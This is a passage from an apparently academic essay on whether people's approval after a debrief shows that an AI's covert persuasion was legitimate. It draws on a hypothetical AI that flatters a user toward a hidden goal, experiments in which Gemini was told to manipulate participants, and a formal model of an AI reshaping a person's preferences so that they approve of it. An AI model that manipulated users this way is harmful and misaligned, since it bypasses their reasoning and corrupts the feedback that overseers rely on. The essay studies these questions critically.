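He is replying to the philosopher Sophie Gibert, who describes manipulation that seems to need no justification. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their prices make the ties look cheap. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent into taking risky shots. A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his insecurity about his masculinity, and owes him no apology. Gibert concludes that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

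Parmer answers that the police owe the hostage taker no apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong by default. He argues that the sales, court and sports cases are more controversial than Gibert allows, and that where such tactics are permissible, the conventions of a competitive activity can explain why. He also doubts that Gibert can account for every wrongful case. In one, Molly wants Tom to give up on Sue and date her instead. Tom isn't tall, so Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that she adds rights as she needs them, with no general theory of which ones people have.

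The disagreement mainly affects what Ruth can complain about, not whether she can complain. If Gibert is right, the compliments may be no worse than the saleswoman's route through the shop, and Ruth's real grievance is that the AI misled her about the purpose of the conversation. If Parmer is right, she can object to the manipulation itself. His appeal to conventions does not obviously excuse the AI, because Ruth did not know she was hearing anything like a sales pitch. She would have a weaker complaint against a chatbot that said at the start that it worked for a firm of advisers.

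### Preferences about how one's mind changes

The strict view can also rest on what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences change, without needing a theory of wrongdoing. They cite Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because it leaves people unable to understand correctly why they want what they want. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character do not have this effect.

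That argument applies to Ruth before the debrief but not after it, since by then she understands why she moved to 70. Ashton and Franklin offer a better reason for her continuing objection. They hold that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works, and they contrast manipulation with self-development, which has the person's permission. Ruth never gave the AI permission, and learning in the debrief what it did doesn't change that.

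Her objection may also be older than the study. If Ruth has disliked flattery all her life, she learns from the debrief only that a rule she already had applies to this conversation. Her verdict then deserves more weight than a flash of annoyance at having been fooled. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak preference about one's own preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. That caution seems to apply here too, and a strict rule that treats any objection as a veto doesn't allow for it.

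### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws the same line between *outcome harm*, which comes from the result of persuasion, and *process harm*, which comes from manipulative elements in how it works. If an AI gave someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and she went on to develop an eating disorder, that would be outcome harm without process harm. Ruth's case looks like the reverse. The paper defines rational persuasion as involving no process harm and manipulation as always involving some, so the link between manipulation and process harm follows from the definitions rather than from evidence.

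El-Sayed and colleagues recommend focusing on the process, partly because people agree more about which methods are bad than about which outcomes are. For example, an AI that persuades people to count calories may help one person and endanger another. They also expect manipulative methods to lead to worse outcomes, because people make worse choices when their reasoning is impaired. That is an empirical claim, and a later Google DeepMind study provides evidence about part of it.

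In that study, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other half they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Participants rated their beliefs and could also take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

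A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the first model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in belief change or behaviour on policy questions. The instructions did strengthen more people's existing views on finance and reverse more people's views on health. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the cue rates in the finance and health conversations are unknown.

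Results for individual cues were mixed too. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other people and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. No cue had a significant association with behaviour. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict whether it succeeds.

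Counting cues cannot replace asking Ruth about the method. Flattery was not among the eight cues, so an AI that flattered her but did nothing worse could have scored zero. Akbulut and colleagues also did not collect participants' judgments of the method. Participants rated the model for qualities such as helpfulness and objectivity before the debrief, when they did not yet know what it had been doing.

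### Tests in law and company policy

European law combines the two kinds of harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The drafts had a similar structure. Franklin and colleagues quote an early draft that required physical or psychological harm. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the 2023 text, which added purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and applied where these impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

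A bad method is therefore necessary for the ban to apply, but not sufficient. Ruth would have no case under a rule like this, because she has changed her mind but made no decision and, as far as anyone knows, has come to no harm. The threshold may suit a law that imposes penalties, but it leaves out most of what a person might object to at a debrief. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold because researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment and because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society.

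The AI company Anthropic applies a test with no such threshold to its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants the models to behave. It permits Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and it defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. This definition does not require the person to be worse off or to mind.

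The person's own view matters to the definition of deception, which concerns false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This is close to the second half of Christman's first condition. The AI that spoke to Ruth would have broken both rules, because it influenced her with compliments and with selective emphasis, which the document counts as a way of deceiving people. If she said after the debrief that she didn't mind, that would be some evidence that she would have consented to the selective emphasis, but it would not make the compliments a legitimate way to persuade her.

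Anthropic also supports the earlier argument about the next person. The company writes that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and that Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices. Ruth's contentment with her own belief is little evidence of whether such a policy is good.

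### Necessary but not sufficient

Someone who says that the method matters may be claiming that method approval is necessary for endorsing a change or that it is sufficient. The strict view makes only the first claim. If $B$ means that Ruth stands by the belief after the debrief and $M$ means that she accepts the method, then

$$\text{Ruth endorses the change} \iff B \text{ and } M$$

This view seems right about whether Ruth endorses the change, because the method is part of the change and she has rejected it, but wrong about whether she endorses the belief, since her objection to a compliment gives her almost no evidence about advisers. Even for the change, it would be pedantic to record that she refused to endorse it if she regrets a single compliment in an otherwise honest conversation. A defender could limit the veto to objections that the person considers serious and that concern something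 that moved her. The second limit is hard to apply, because Ruth may not know how many of her 30 points came from the flattery.

The claim that approving of the method is sufficient is much weaker. If Ruth has no complaint about the AI but has gone back to 40, she no longer holds the new belief, so she has nothing to stand by. Even if she keeps the new belief, Mele's objection applies, because a good history does not guarantee that she has any reason to hold it now. Approval can also reflect low standards. Someone who assumes that every adviser, salesman and chatbot flatters people will readily accept flattery from an AI.

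## The view that neither answer proves endorsement

Ruth's standards for acceptable influence might themselves come from the AI. Suppose that, besides praising her judgement, it told her that sensible people expect a little flattery when they talk about money and that only insecure people resent it. At the debrief, she says that an adviser is worth paying for and that she has no complaint about the compliments. This counts as endorsement on both the lenient and the strict view. A sceptic would hesitate, because Ruth got both the belief and the standard she uses to excuse the method from the conversation she is judging.

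The sceptic worries about self-produced approval, which exists only because the influence being judged brought it about. A good maths teacher also helps to bring about her pupils' approval, but their approval is not self-produced, because they can now do things with algebra that would give anyone a reason to value it. Ruth's approval is self-produced if she would withdraw it once the AI's effect on her wore off. Even if most approval is not like this, the sceptic argues, a favourable answer sounds the same in either case, so the answer alone cannot prove that someone endorses the change.

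### Consent that an influence produces

Philosophers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether later consent could justify paternalism, or coercing people for their own good. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based her answer on the person's actual consent. Her conditions, which Van De Veer (1979) quotes in a critical reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, allow the consent to come before or after the interference. If it comes after, the person may consent explicitly, or she may be disposed to consent once someone asks her or gives her relevant information. The last case is very close to a debrief. Ruth would satisfy it if she said "I don't mind" on learning about the flattery. However, the AI was not acting for her good, so only the structure of Carter's argument applies here.

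Brainwashing is the obvious difficulty, and Van De Veer's reply already mentions it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting afterwards to whatever he has done to them. If later consent always justified an earlier act, the scientist could justify anything he did. Chwang nevertheless thinks later consent can count, and he points out that brainwashing would invalidate prior consent too. If the scientist brainwashed people on Monday into agreeing to an operation on Tuesday, their agreement would be worthless, but nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless in general. Chwang thinks how consent is caused matters more than when it is given. Brainwashing is a bad way to produce consent because it bypasses people's rational faculties.

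It is harder to say which routes are good. If someone had an opinion before being brainwashed, that opinion should count for more than the later one. But children raised in a cult have no earlier opinion, because they grew up with the values by which they now approve of their upbringing. The same is true of children raised well. An influence can therefore be acceptable even if it helped produce its own approval, and Chwang leaves open exactly what separates good routes from bad ones. A sceptic can object that if researchers must decide whether flattery was an acceptable route before they can trust Ruth's approval, they cannot use her approval to show that it was.

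Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, objects to later consent even where nobody has tampered with the person's mind. In Sun's example, a patient needs surgery on a broken nose and tells the surgeon he does not want cosmetic work. The surgeon is very good at predicting what patients will like and does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient loves his new nose and does not want to press charges, but Sun argues that the surgeon seriously wronged him, because his feelings afterwards cannot settle whether he consented. His delight may still be sound, since the nose may suit him. The surgeon's skill at prediction raises a separate problem with using approval as a test. An AI that could predict which people would forgive flattery could flatter only them, and almost all of them would then approve at the debrief without the AI having changed anyone's standards.

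### Nudges that create the values that endorse them

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a problem that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised for the "as judged by themselves" test. He imagines that he prefers to remain child-free and that the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child, comes to value being a parent far more than his old life, and is glad of the nudge. More information, unlimited time to think and the removal of every bias wouldn't change his answer, because the test corrects for mistakes and his new values are not a mistake. A debrief wouldn't help either, because it supplies facts and he isn't missing any.

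Pettigrew also distinguishes two questions that resemble the two put to Ruth. A person who wants to be the author of her own life may be glad of a choice without being glad that a nudge led her to it, so he thinks the test should ask about the nudge as well. The adoptive parent answers both questions favourably. The parent also meets a standard Pettigrew attributes to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, on which autonomous people endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. This is a problem for the strict view, because asking a second question gives little protection if the same influence can produce both answers. Pettigrew thinks nudging people in this way can still be wrong, for the separate reason that it lets a powerful government shape its citizens' ends. His earlier, shorter *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) adds that even prolonged subliminal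 messaging or emotional blackmail might pass the test if the parent valued the outcome enough.

An obvious fix is to ask people before the nudge as well as after it. With beliefs, the earlier question would have to be about the method, because requiring people to endorse a new belief before they hold it would rule out learning anything. When Ruth's rating is 40, she does not endorse a rating of 70, but she could say whether she accepts flattery as a way of changing her mind.

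Even for choices, Pettigrew finds that asking twice is not enough. In another of his cases, someone values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. If he becomes a parent, those values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times and would welcome the nudge at both times, although it takes him from a life he values highly to one he hardly values at all. Pettigrew's solution is to combine the values that a person holds at different times. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight and the future self has one-quarter, parenthood scores

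$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 128+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 12=99$$

which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails.

The same weights give a different result in the first case. There, the person values parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but adopting would raise the value of parenthood to 128:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 8+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 128=38$$

Since 38 is more than 12, Pettigrew accepts the nudge. On these numbers, the nudge would pass even if the future self had only 4% of the weight. A sceptic can object that the 128 exists only because of the nudge, so an influence passes more easily the more intensely it makes people love the result. Pettigrew can reply that people may give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them. That limits the problem, but the verdict then depends heavily on how far the earlier self trusts the later one, and a person can't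 settle that by consulting the later self.

### An AI that can change its own judge

An AI could learn to produce its own approval without any developer intending it. Carroll and colleagues, in the paper that describes Alice and her guilt-free diet, study this with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The new model lets the reward function change as well. It works like this:

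1. At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$ and the person is in cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
2. The AI takes an action $a_t$.
3. The action may change the world, the person or both, which produces $s_{t+1}$ and $\theta_{t+1}$.
4. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so two versions of the same person can score the same step differently.

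Someone then has to decide which version's scores count. In the paper's main example, an AI can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he naturally is scores each showing at −100, but after his conversion he scores each one at +100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

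| Who scores the three actions | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

The last row uses what Carroll and colleagues call final reward. Over $H$ steps, it is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The final state $\theta_H$ appears in every term, so the converted Bob scores even the action that converted him. Carroll and colleagues describe this as "carte blanche" for influence. If Bob scores each action as it happens, converting him becomes worthwhile only at the third step, but with final reward it is worthwhile after one step. Ruth's verdict at a debrief belongs in the last row, because she gives it from the state the conversation left her in. Kanwal and Tran's measure of dissatisfaction belongs there too. Ruth has one advantage over Bob, because the debrief changes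 her state before she answers. How much this helps depends on how much, if any, of the AI's effect the information undoes.

Letting the earlier self decide creates a different problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, an AI that serves them would keep him one, and would convert him back if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, if Ruth at 40 had the final say, she could veto good arguments that she would later be grateful for.

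Their most cautious option requires every version of the person to rate the AI's conduct at least as highly as its doing nothing. If $\pi$ is the AI's way of acting, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing and $EU_\theta$ is the score that version $\theta$ expects, the condition is

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

An AI that meets this condition gains nothing by creating a grateful version of Bob, because the ungrateful version keeps his veto. But the condition also prevents the AI from doing anything for Bob, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it may be too restrictive in many settings. Some version of Ruth would probably prefer not to have discussed money at all, and the condition would let her block even an honest conversation.

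Carroll and colleagues also observe that one can't tell from the mathematics which Bob to trust. They can use the same numbers to describe a case in which the influence seems desirable, such as an AI introducing someone to a sport that he dreads at first and later loves. Judging whether the later self's approval deserves respect requires knowing what the influence was and how it worked. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model doesn't explicitly include preferences about being influenced. Adding them would amount to including method approval. The model would then be more realistic, but Ashton and Franklin's worry that a system might change those preferences too would remain.

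### The symmetry test

Sceptics can imagine a second AI that flatters an exact copy of Ruth in the other direction, moving the copy from the same starting point of 40 down to 20. Ruth and her copy both learn what happened, stand by their new beliefs, and don't mind the method. If endorsement were enough to show that a change was legitimate, both changes would be legitimate, even though flattery led the same person to opposite conclusions. A researcher therefore cannot use their endorsements to decide which change to trust, or whether to trust either.

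It doesn't follow that both changes were illegitimate or that either Ruth is insincere. If the two AIs had relied on honest arguments, each Ruth might have reached a reasonable view of a question that depends partly on values. The test shows only that endorsement is poor evidence when people give it as readily after a bad influence as after a good one.

Probabilities make this more exact. Let $E$ mean that a person endorses the change and $L$ that the change was legitimate. Then

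$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(\text{not }L\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid \text{not }L)}\times\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}$$

Suppose a researcher initially gives a change a 50% chance of being legitimate. If 80% of people endorse legitimate changes and 80% endorse illegitimate ones, learning that Ruth endorses her change leaves that probability at 50%. If only 40% endorse illegitimate ones, her endorsement raises it to 67%. The sceptical view is therefore strongest as a claim about proof. To show that endorsement isn't even evidence, a sceptic would have to show that the two rates are equal, which a single imagined pair of Ruths can't establish.

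The test also applies to the method. An AI could persuade one Ruth that flattery is ordinary courtesy and the other that it is an insult, and they would then give opposite verdicts on the same compliments. So an influence can produce condemnation as well as approval. In the original case, however, the AI flattered Ruth to win her over and gained nothing by making her angry. Her condemnation is therefore hard to explain as a product of the flattery, though a strongly worded debrief might have encouraged it. If she keeps the belief but condemns the method, a sceptic has more reason to doubt the belief than the condemnation.

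Researchers cannot copy people, but they can assign similar people at random to opposite influences. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media. These people took the assistant's side in their paragraphs twice as often as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more of them reported that view as their own. This is the first half of a symmetry test. The second half would be to debrief both AI-assisted groups and ask whether they stand by their opinions.

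### A belief that is only left over

Ruth might also stand by her belief even if the AI did not change her standards. Beliefs can outlast the evidence that produced them, and the person who holds a leftover belief may find it hard to tell from a considered one.

The psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard demonstrated this in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975). They asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, then told some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got 10, regardless of how well they had done. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance. After this ordinary debrief, people who had heard the high score still thought they were better at the task than people who had heard the low one. In a second experiment, observers who overheard the scores and the debrief also kept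 their false impressions.

That result resembles the symmetry test. The researchers assigned scores at random, and each group went on believing part of what it heard. In the second experiment, they also tried a fuller debrief, explaining how impressions can survive the loss of their evidence. This generally removed people's false impressions of their own ability. So a belief that survives an ordinary debrief may not survive a better one, and how many people seem to endorse a change could depend on how well the researchers explain it. Some participants may have dropped the impression because the explanation made clear they were supposed to. Ruth's case also differs, because her debrief did not discredit the sound argument.

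A recent study found that warnings did not reduce an AI's influence on people's attitudes. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons while an AI suggested text that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text. That would be about 12 points on Ruth's scale.

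Most participants were unaware of the bias. The researchers warned some people about it before they wrote and told others afterwards. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says the team was surprised that neither step reduced the shift in their opinions.

The warning afterwards is close to a debrief, so this is some evidence that beliefs survive debriefing. It is much weaker evidence that people endorse those beliefs. Someone can accept that an assistant was biased and still assume that it affected only other people. She then has no reason to reconsider her attitude, and if she says she stands by it, she isn't judging the change, because she thinks it never happened. Ruth could make the same mistake if the researchers told her about the flattery without showing her that she had moved from 40 to 70.

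Another 2026 experiment found that a warning can work. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists accept. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning told people that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources, and showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Among people who saw it, agreement fell by 0.86 points:

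$$\frac{1.20-0.86}{1.20}\approx 0.28$$

The warning reduced the effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16–40%). It also made complete reversals less common. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who saw one.

People received this warning before the conversation, so they could use it while the AI was arguing, and they wrote more and pushed back more than the unwarned group. A debrief comes after the arguing is over. But timing can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because the early warning about autocomplete also failed. One difference may be that a chatbot openly makes a case, which gives people something to argue with, whereas autocomplete suggests the next few words of their own paragraph. The content of the warning also mattered. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a message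 about bias that took no political side, and both of their partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than this message.

The warned group did not necessarily judge better either. The AI was correcting misconceptions, so in this experiment greater resistance left people further from the expert view. If Ruth fell from 70 to 55 after a debrief, a researcher could not assume that she had thought more carefully than if she had stayed at 67, because she might just have become suspicious of AI.

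### Telling inertia from endorsement

Someone who trusts people's own verdicts can reply that researchers can test for inertia. If Ruth still holds the belief only because nothing has changed her mind, she should have trouble explaining it, or she may lose it over time or after hearing the other side.

Asking for reasons is the easiest check. If Ruth says "I just still think so," her rating may be left over from the conversation. If she explains what it cost her to sell a fund in a bad month, her belief has some support, and new grounds would be especially reassuring. But people can give reasons for beliefs they hold on other grounds, and coming up with those reasons may even help a false belief survive. Someone who is told she has a gift for spotting real suicide notes might credit her sensitivity to how people write, and she can go on believing in the gift after learning that her score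 was invented. Asking can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, and that how researchers elicit a preference can help create it. Ruth might become more attached to her 67 by defending it. Her reasons can show that the belief has support now, but not that she holds it because of that support.

Waiting a month helps test other explanations, because a wish to look consistent or lingering pleasure in the compliments should be weaker by then. If Ruth has fallen from 67 to 45, those influences may have been holding her rating up. She may also just have forgotten a good argument, so a drop doesn't prove that she never endorsed the belief. A stable rating doesn't prove endorsement either, since inertia can also last. Chatbots have reduced people's conspiracy beliefs for at least two months, which is too long for a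 passing mood but doesn't by itself show that anyone reflected on the change. Participants may also forget the debrief before the belief fades, so researchers should repeat its main points before they ask again.

If Ruth's answers go up and down, the researchers must decide which one counts. Chwang discusses this problem for consent and doubts there is an easy rule. The latest answer isn't always the best, because the person may have been better informed or calmer earlier. He cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's suggestion that the most voluntary decision should count. For Ruth, that would probably be an answer she gave with the debrief fresh in her mind and no one pressing her, which may be neither her first nor her last.

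Presenting the other side is the most demanding check, and it answers most of Sugden's objection about one-sided presentation. But if Ruth drops the belief after hearing the best case against advisers, she may have corrected the AI's influence or yielded to whoever spoke to her last.

A comparison between groups reduces that uncertainty. Suppose one AI has moved a group of people up to an average of 70 and another has moved a similar group down to 20. The researchers give both groups the same balanced material, and the averages become 57 and 52. The share of the gap that has closed is

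$$1-\frac{57-52}{70-20}=0.9$$

People's current views depend very little on which AI they met. If the averages had moved only to 66 and 24, just 16% of the gap would have closed, and most of the AIs' effect would remain. Even then, some people in each group might have weighed both sides and reached different conclusions about a question of value. The comparison can show that people's final views mostly follow the AI they happened to meet, but it can't identify which individuals have thought the question through.

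All of this concerns the belief, so approval of the method needs a separate check. The researchers could describe the AI's tactics to people who never talked to it and ask whether those tactics were acceptable. If the participants are much more tolerant of flattery than this comparison group, the AI may have changed their standards. Alternatively, the researchers could ask participants about several kinds of influence, including flattery, a few weeks before the study, so that participants can't infer the AI's method from the question. Neither design would detect standards that everyone had already acquired from years of advertising or from other AI systems.

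Pettigrew addresses that kind of background influence in a more recent essay for the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026). He argues that consent can be less than fully effective even when it comes from preferences that people genuinely have and reflectively endorse. In one example, a person gives away an ornament because her family used to punish her for wanting anything for herself. He contrasts her with Holt, who gives in to unjust pressure to have a child. Through close attention to the child, Holt comes to see parenting differently and to value it, and Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective. Both faced unjust pressure, but Holt's change left more room for Holt's own judgement.

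We can draw the same distinction for Ruth without asking her to vouch for her own approval. If the AI got her to look closely at advisers' fees and at what her past decisions had cost her, it gave her information that could have led her to conclude that an adviser was a waste of money. But she was given a reason to stop asking whether the compliments had influenced her if the AI told her that only insecure people resent compliments.

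## Whether people judge the method separately from the result

All three views depend on Ruth being able to give two distinct answers. If she excuses the flattery only because she likes the belief it led her to, her rating of the method is partly a rating of the belief, and researchers learn little more from asking about both than from asking about one. This effect, called spillover, can also happen in reverse, when anger about the flattery makes her mark down a belief she would otherwise keep.

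### Patients who came to agree that they had needed hospital

The clearest evidence that people can judge a method separately from its result comes from psychiatry. Some psychiatrists have defended involuntary admission with the "thank you" theory, which holds that patients who refuse hospital will later be grateful that doctors overruled them. Gardner and colleagues tested this theory in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About two-thirds had entered voluntarily. The researchers interviewed 270 of the 433 again a few weeks after discharge, when nobody could compel them to accept treatment.

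Of the patients interviewed twice, 64 had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital. At the second interview, 33 of these (52%) said they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 patients (5%) changed their minds in the opposite direction. Yet patients' average ratings of how much others had coerced them and how fairly they had been treated during the admission hardly changed.

That stability counts against the idea that the 33 patients changed their minds because they were in a better mood. People are usually in better spirits at home than during their first two days on a psychiatric ward, and this may lead them to give kinder answers to any question about the past. But a better mood should also have improved the ratings of coercion and fairness, and the small, non-significant differences went towards more coercion and less fairness. The same reasoning counts against the suspicion that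 patients gave favourable answers because they feared that critics would end up back in hospital. Gardner and colleagues could not rule out that some patients had doubts all along but would not admit them while others were putting pressure on them.

The two judgements were still connected. The article's figures give this breakdown for the 63 patients who had denied needing hospital and whose answers on both points are known:

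| Feeling at admission | Later said they had needed hospital | Still said they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt coerced | 20 (44%) | 25 (56%) |
| Did not feel coerced | 13 (72%) | 5 (28%) |

Patients who had felt coerced were less likely to change their minds. Resentment may have stopped some of them from conceding that the doctors were right, which would be spillover from the method to the result. But families and doctors may also have pushed hardest on the patients most convinced they were well, who would have been hard to persuade anyway. The link was modest. The figures in the table correspond to a correlation of about 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, and 20 of the 33 patients who changed their minds had felt coerced. Patients who had felt angry or deceived at admission were about as likely to change their minds as the others.

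The study doesn't quite support counting those 20 patients as *kept but condemned*. Their feelings of coercion date from admission, and the article doesn't report what each of them said about the coercion later. A patient can also feel coerced without objecting, for example if she says that her family forced her into hospital and that they were right to.

The stable averages are weaker evidence than they look, too. They seem to cover everyone interviewed twice, and the 33 patients who changed their minds were only about an eighth of that group. If each of them had lowered their coercion rating by a full point on its 0–5 scale, the overall average would have fallen by only

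$$\frac{33}{270}\times 1\approx 0.12$$

The study therefore makes a general improvement in mood unlikely, but the patients who changed their minds could have come to view the method more favourably without it showing in the averages.

The judgements are probably also easier to separate after forced treatment than after persuasion. Coercion got the patients into hospital, but the treatment, or feeling better afterwards, presumably convinced them they had needed it. The AI's flattery influenced Ruth's belief directly. Her case would be closer to theirs if the flattery had only kept her in the conversation and the argument about selling in a bad month had convinced her.

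*Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission in Patients Hospitalized for Eating Disorders* (2007) later found the same pattern among 139 patients at a specialist programme. Of the 46 who did not agree at admission that they needed to be there, 20 (43%) agreed two weeks later, while average ratings of coercion, pressure and fairness stayed stable. In this group of 46, 17 of the 30 adults changed their minds, but only 3 of the 16 under-18s did. All the adults had entered voluntarily, so this is a little closer to persuasion, although such patients often enter under pressure from relatives, employers or clinicians. However, the stable ratings are again averages over all the patients, and the patients were still in treatment when they gave their second answers, so they may have wanted to please the staff.

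### Defaults that change choices but not ratings

Experiments on nudges involve no force and let researchers control the method. *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges* (Michaelsen, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Gothenburg, includes three experiments with 2,083 people that Michaelsen ran with two colleagues. They studied defaults, the options that take effect unless a person changes them. In two experiments, participants imagined moving into a flat and chose between standard and more expensive green versions of ten appliances. In the third, participants decided whether to give a real 20-cent bonus to hurricane relief.

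In each experiment, the researchers made the green or charitable option the default for some people, made the other option the default for others, and gave a third group no default. They then measured autonomy by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they had felt in control of the decision.

| Experiment | Measure | Green or charitable default | No default | Opposite default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
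| Appliances, 290 people | Green appliances chosen | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| | Autonomy | 7.88 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| Appliances, 606 people | Green appliances chosen | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
| | Autonomy | 7.84 | 7.72 | 7.49 |
| Donation, 1,187 people | Share who donated | 44.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| | Autonomy | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.90 |

The defaults changed what people chose but barely changed how free they felt or how satisfied they were with their choice. In the donation experiment, people with the charitable default saw the format as slightly more of a threat to their freedom of choice (2.95 out of 9, against 2.55 with no default), but they did not object to it significantly more. They seem to have noticed that someone was steering them but, on average, not to have minded.

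In the second and third experiments, the researchers also told half the participants that the format could influence their choice, and in which direction. This made no measurable difference to the ratings in the appliance experiment. In the donation experiment, it lowered the autonomy rating from 7.99 to 7.84 and raised the perceived threat rating from 2.51 to 2.85, which are small changes on a nine-point scale.

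Unlike debriefs, these disclosures came before people chose, so people could take them into account. But 38% of those who received the disclosure in the appliance experiment failed a question about its content, as did 47% in the donation experiment. Among those who passed in the donation experiment, the default no longer had a statistically significant effect on giving. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that, for the people who best understood the method, the default changed their choices but not their ratings.

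The ratings may be flat because participants considered the default and found it acceptable, or because they hardly thought about it and assumed, as people tend to, that their choices were their own. In the second case, the ratings would not be a judgement of the method.

There is also a hint of spillover in the donation experiment. People who gave their bonus away reported more autonomy and objected less to the format than people who kept it. Donors objected less even when the default was to keep the money, so the difference probably isn't just people liking a format that suited them. Feeling good about donating may have improved their opinion of the format, though people who donate may also just give more favourable ratings.

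### Changing the method while the aim stays the same

A more direct test is to keep the aim the same, change the method and see whether people rate it differently. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, asked 455 people to imagine that a new flat came with a list of optional green amenities. One group saw a form with every amenity already selected, another saw an open appeal to think of the environment and choose as many as possible, and a third saw a neutral list. The researchers explained each technique and asked people how autonomous they would expect to feel.

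People who imagined the default expected less autonomy (3.36 out of 5) than those who imagined the appeal or the neutral list (both 3.89). The default and the appeal had the same aim, so the difference must come from the method. Concealment seems to have been the main problem. In a later experiment with 750 people, the researchers left out the explanation that most people are unaware of such influence, and the default reduced expected autonomy less. If people react similarly to AI, Ruth might object much less to an open attempt to change her mind than to a hidden one, even if both left her with an equally good opinion of advisers.

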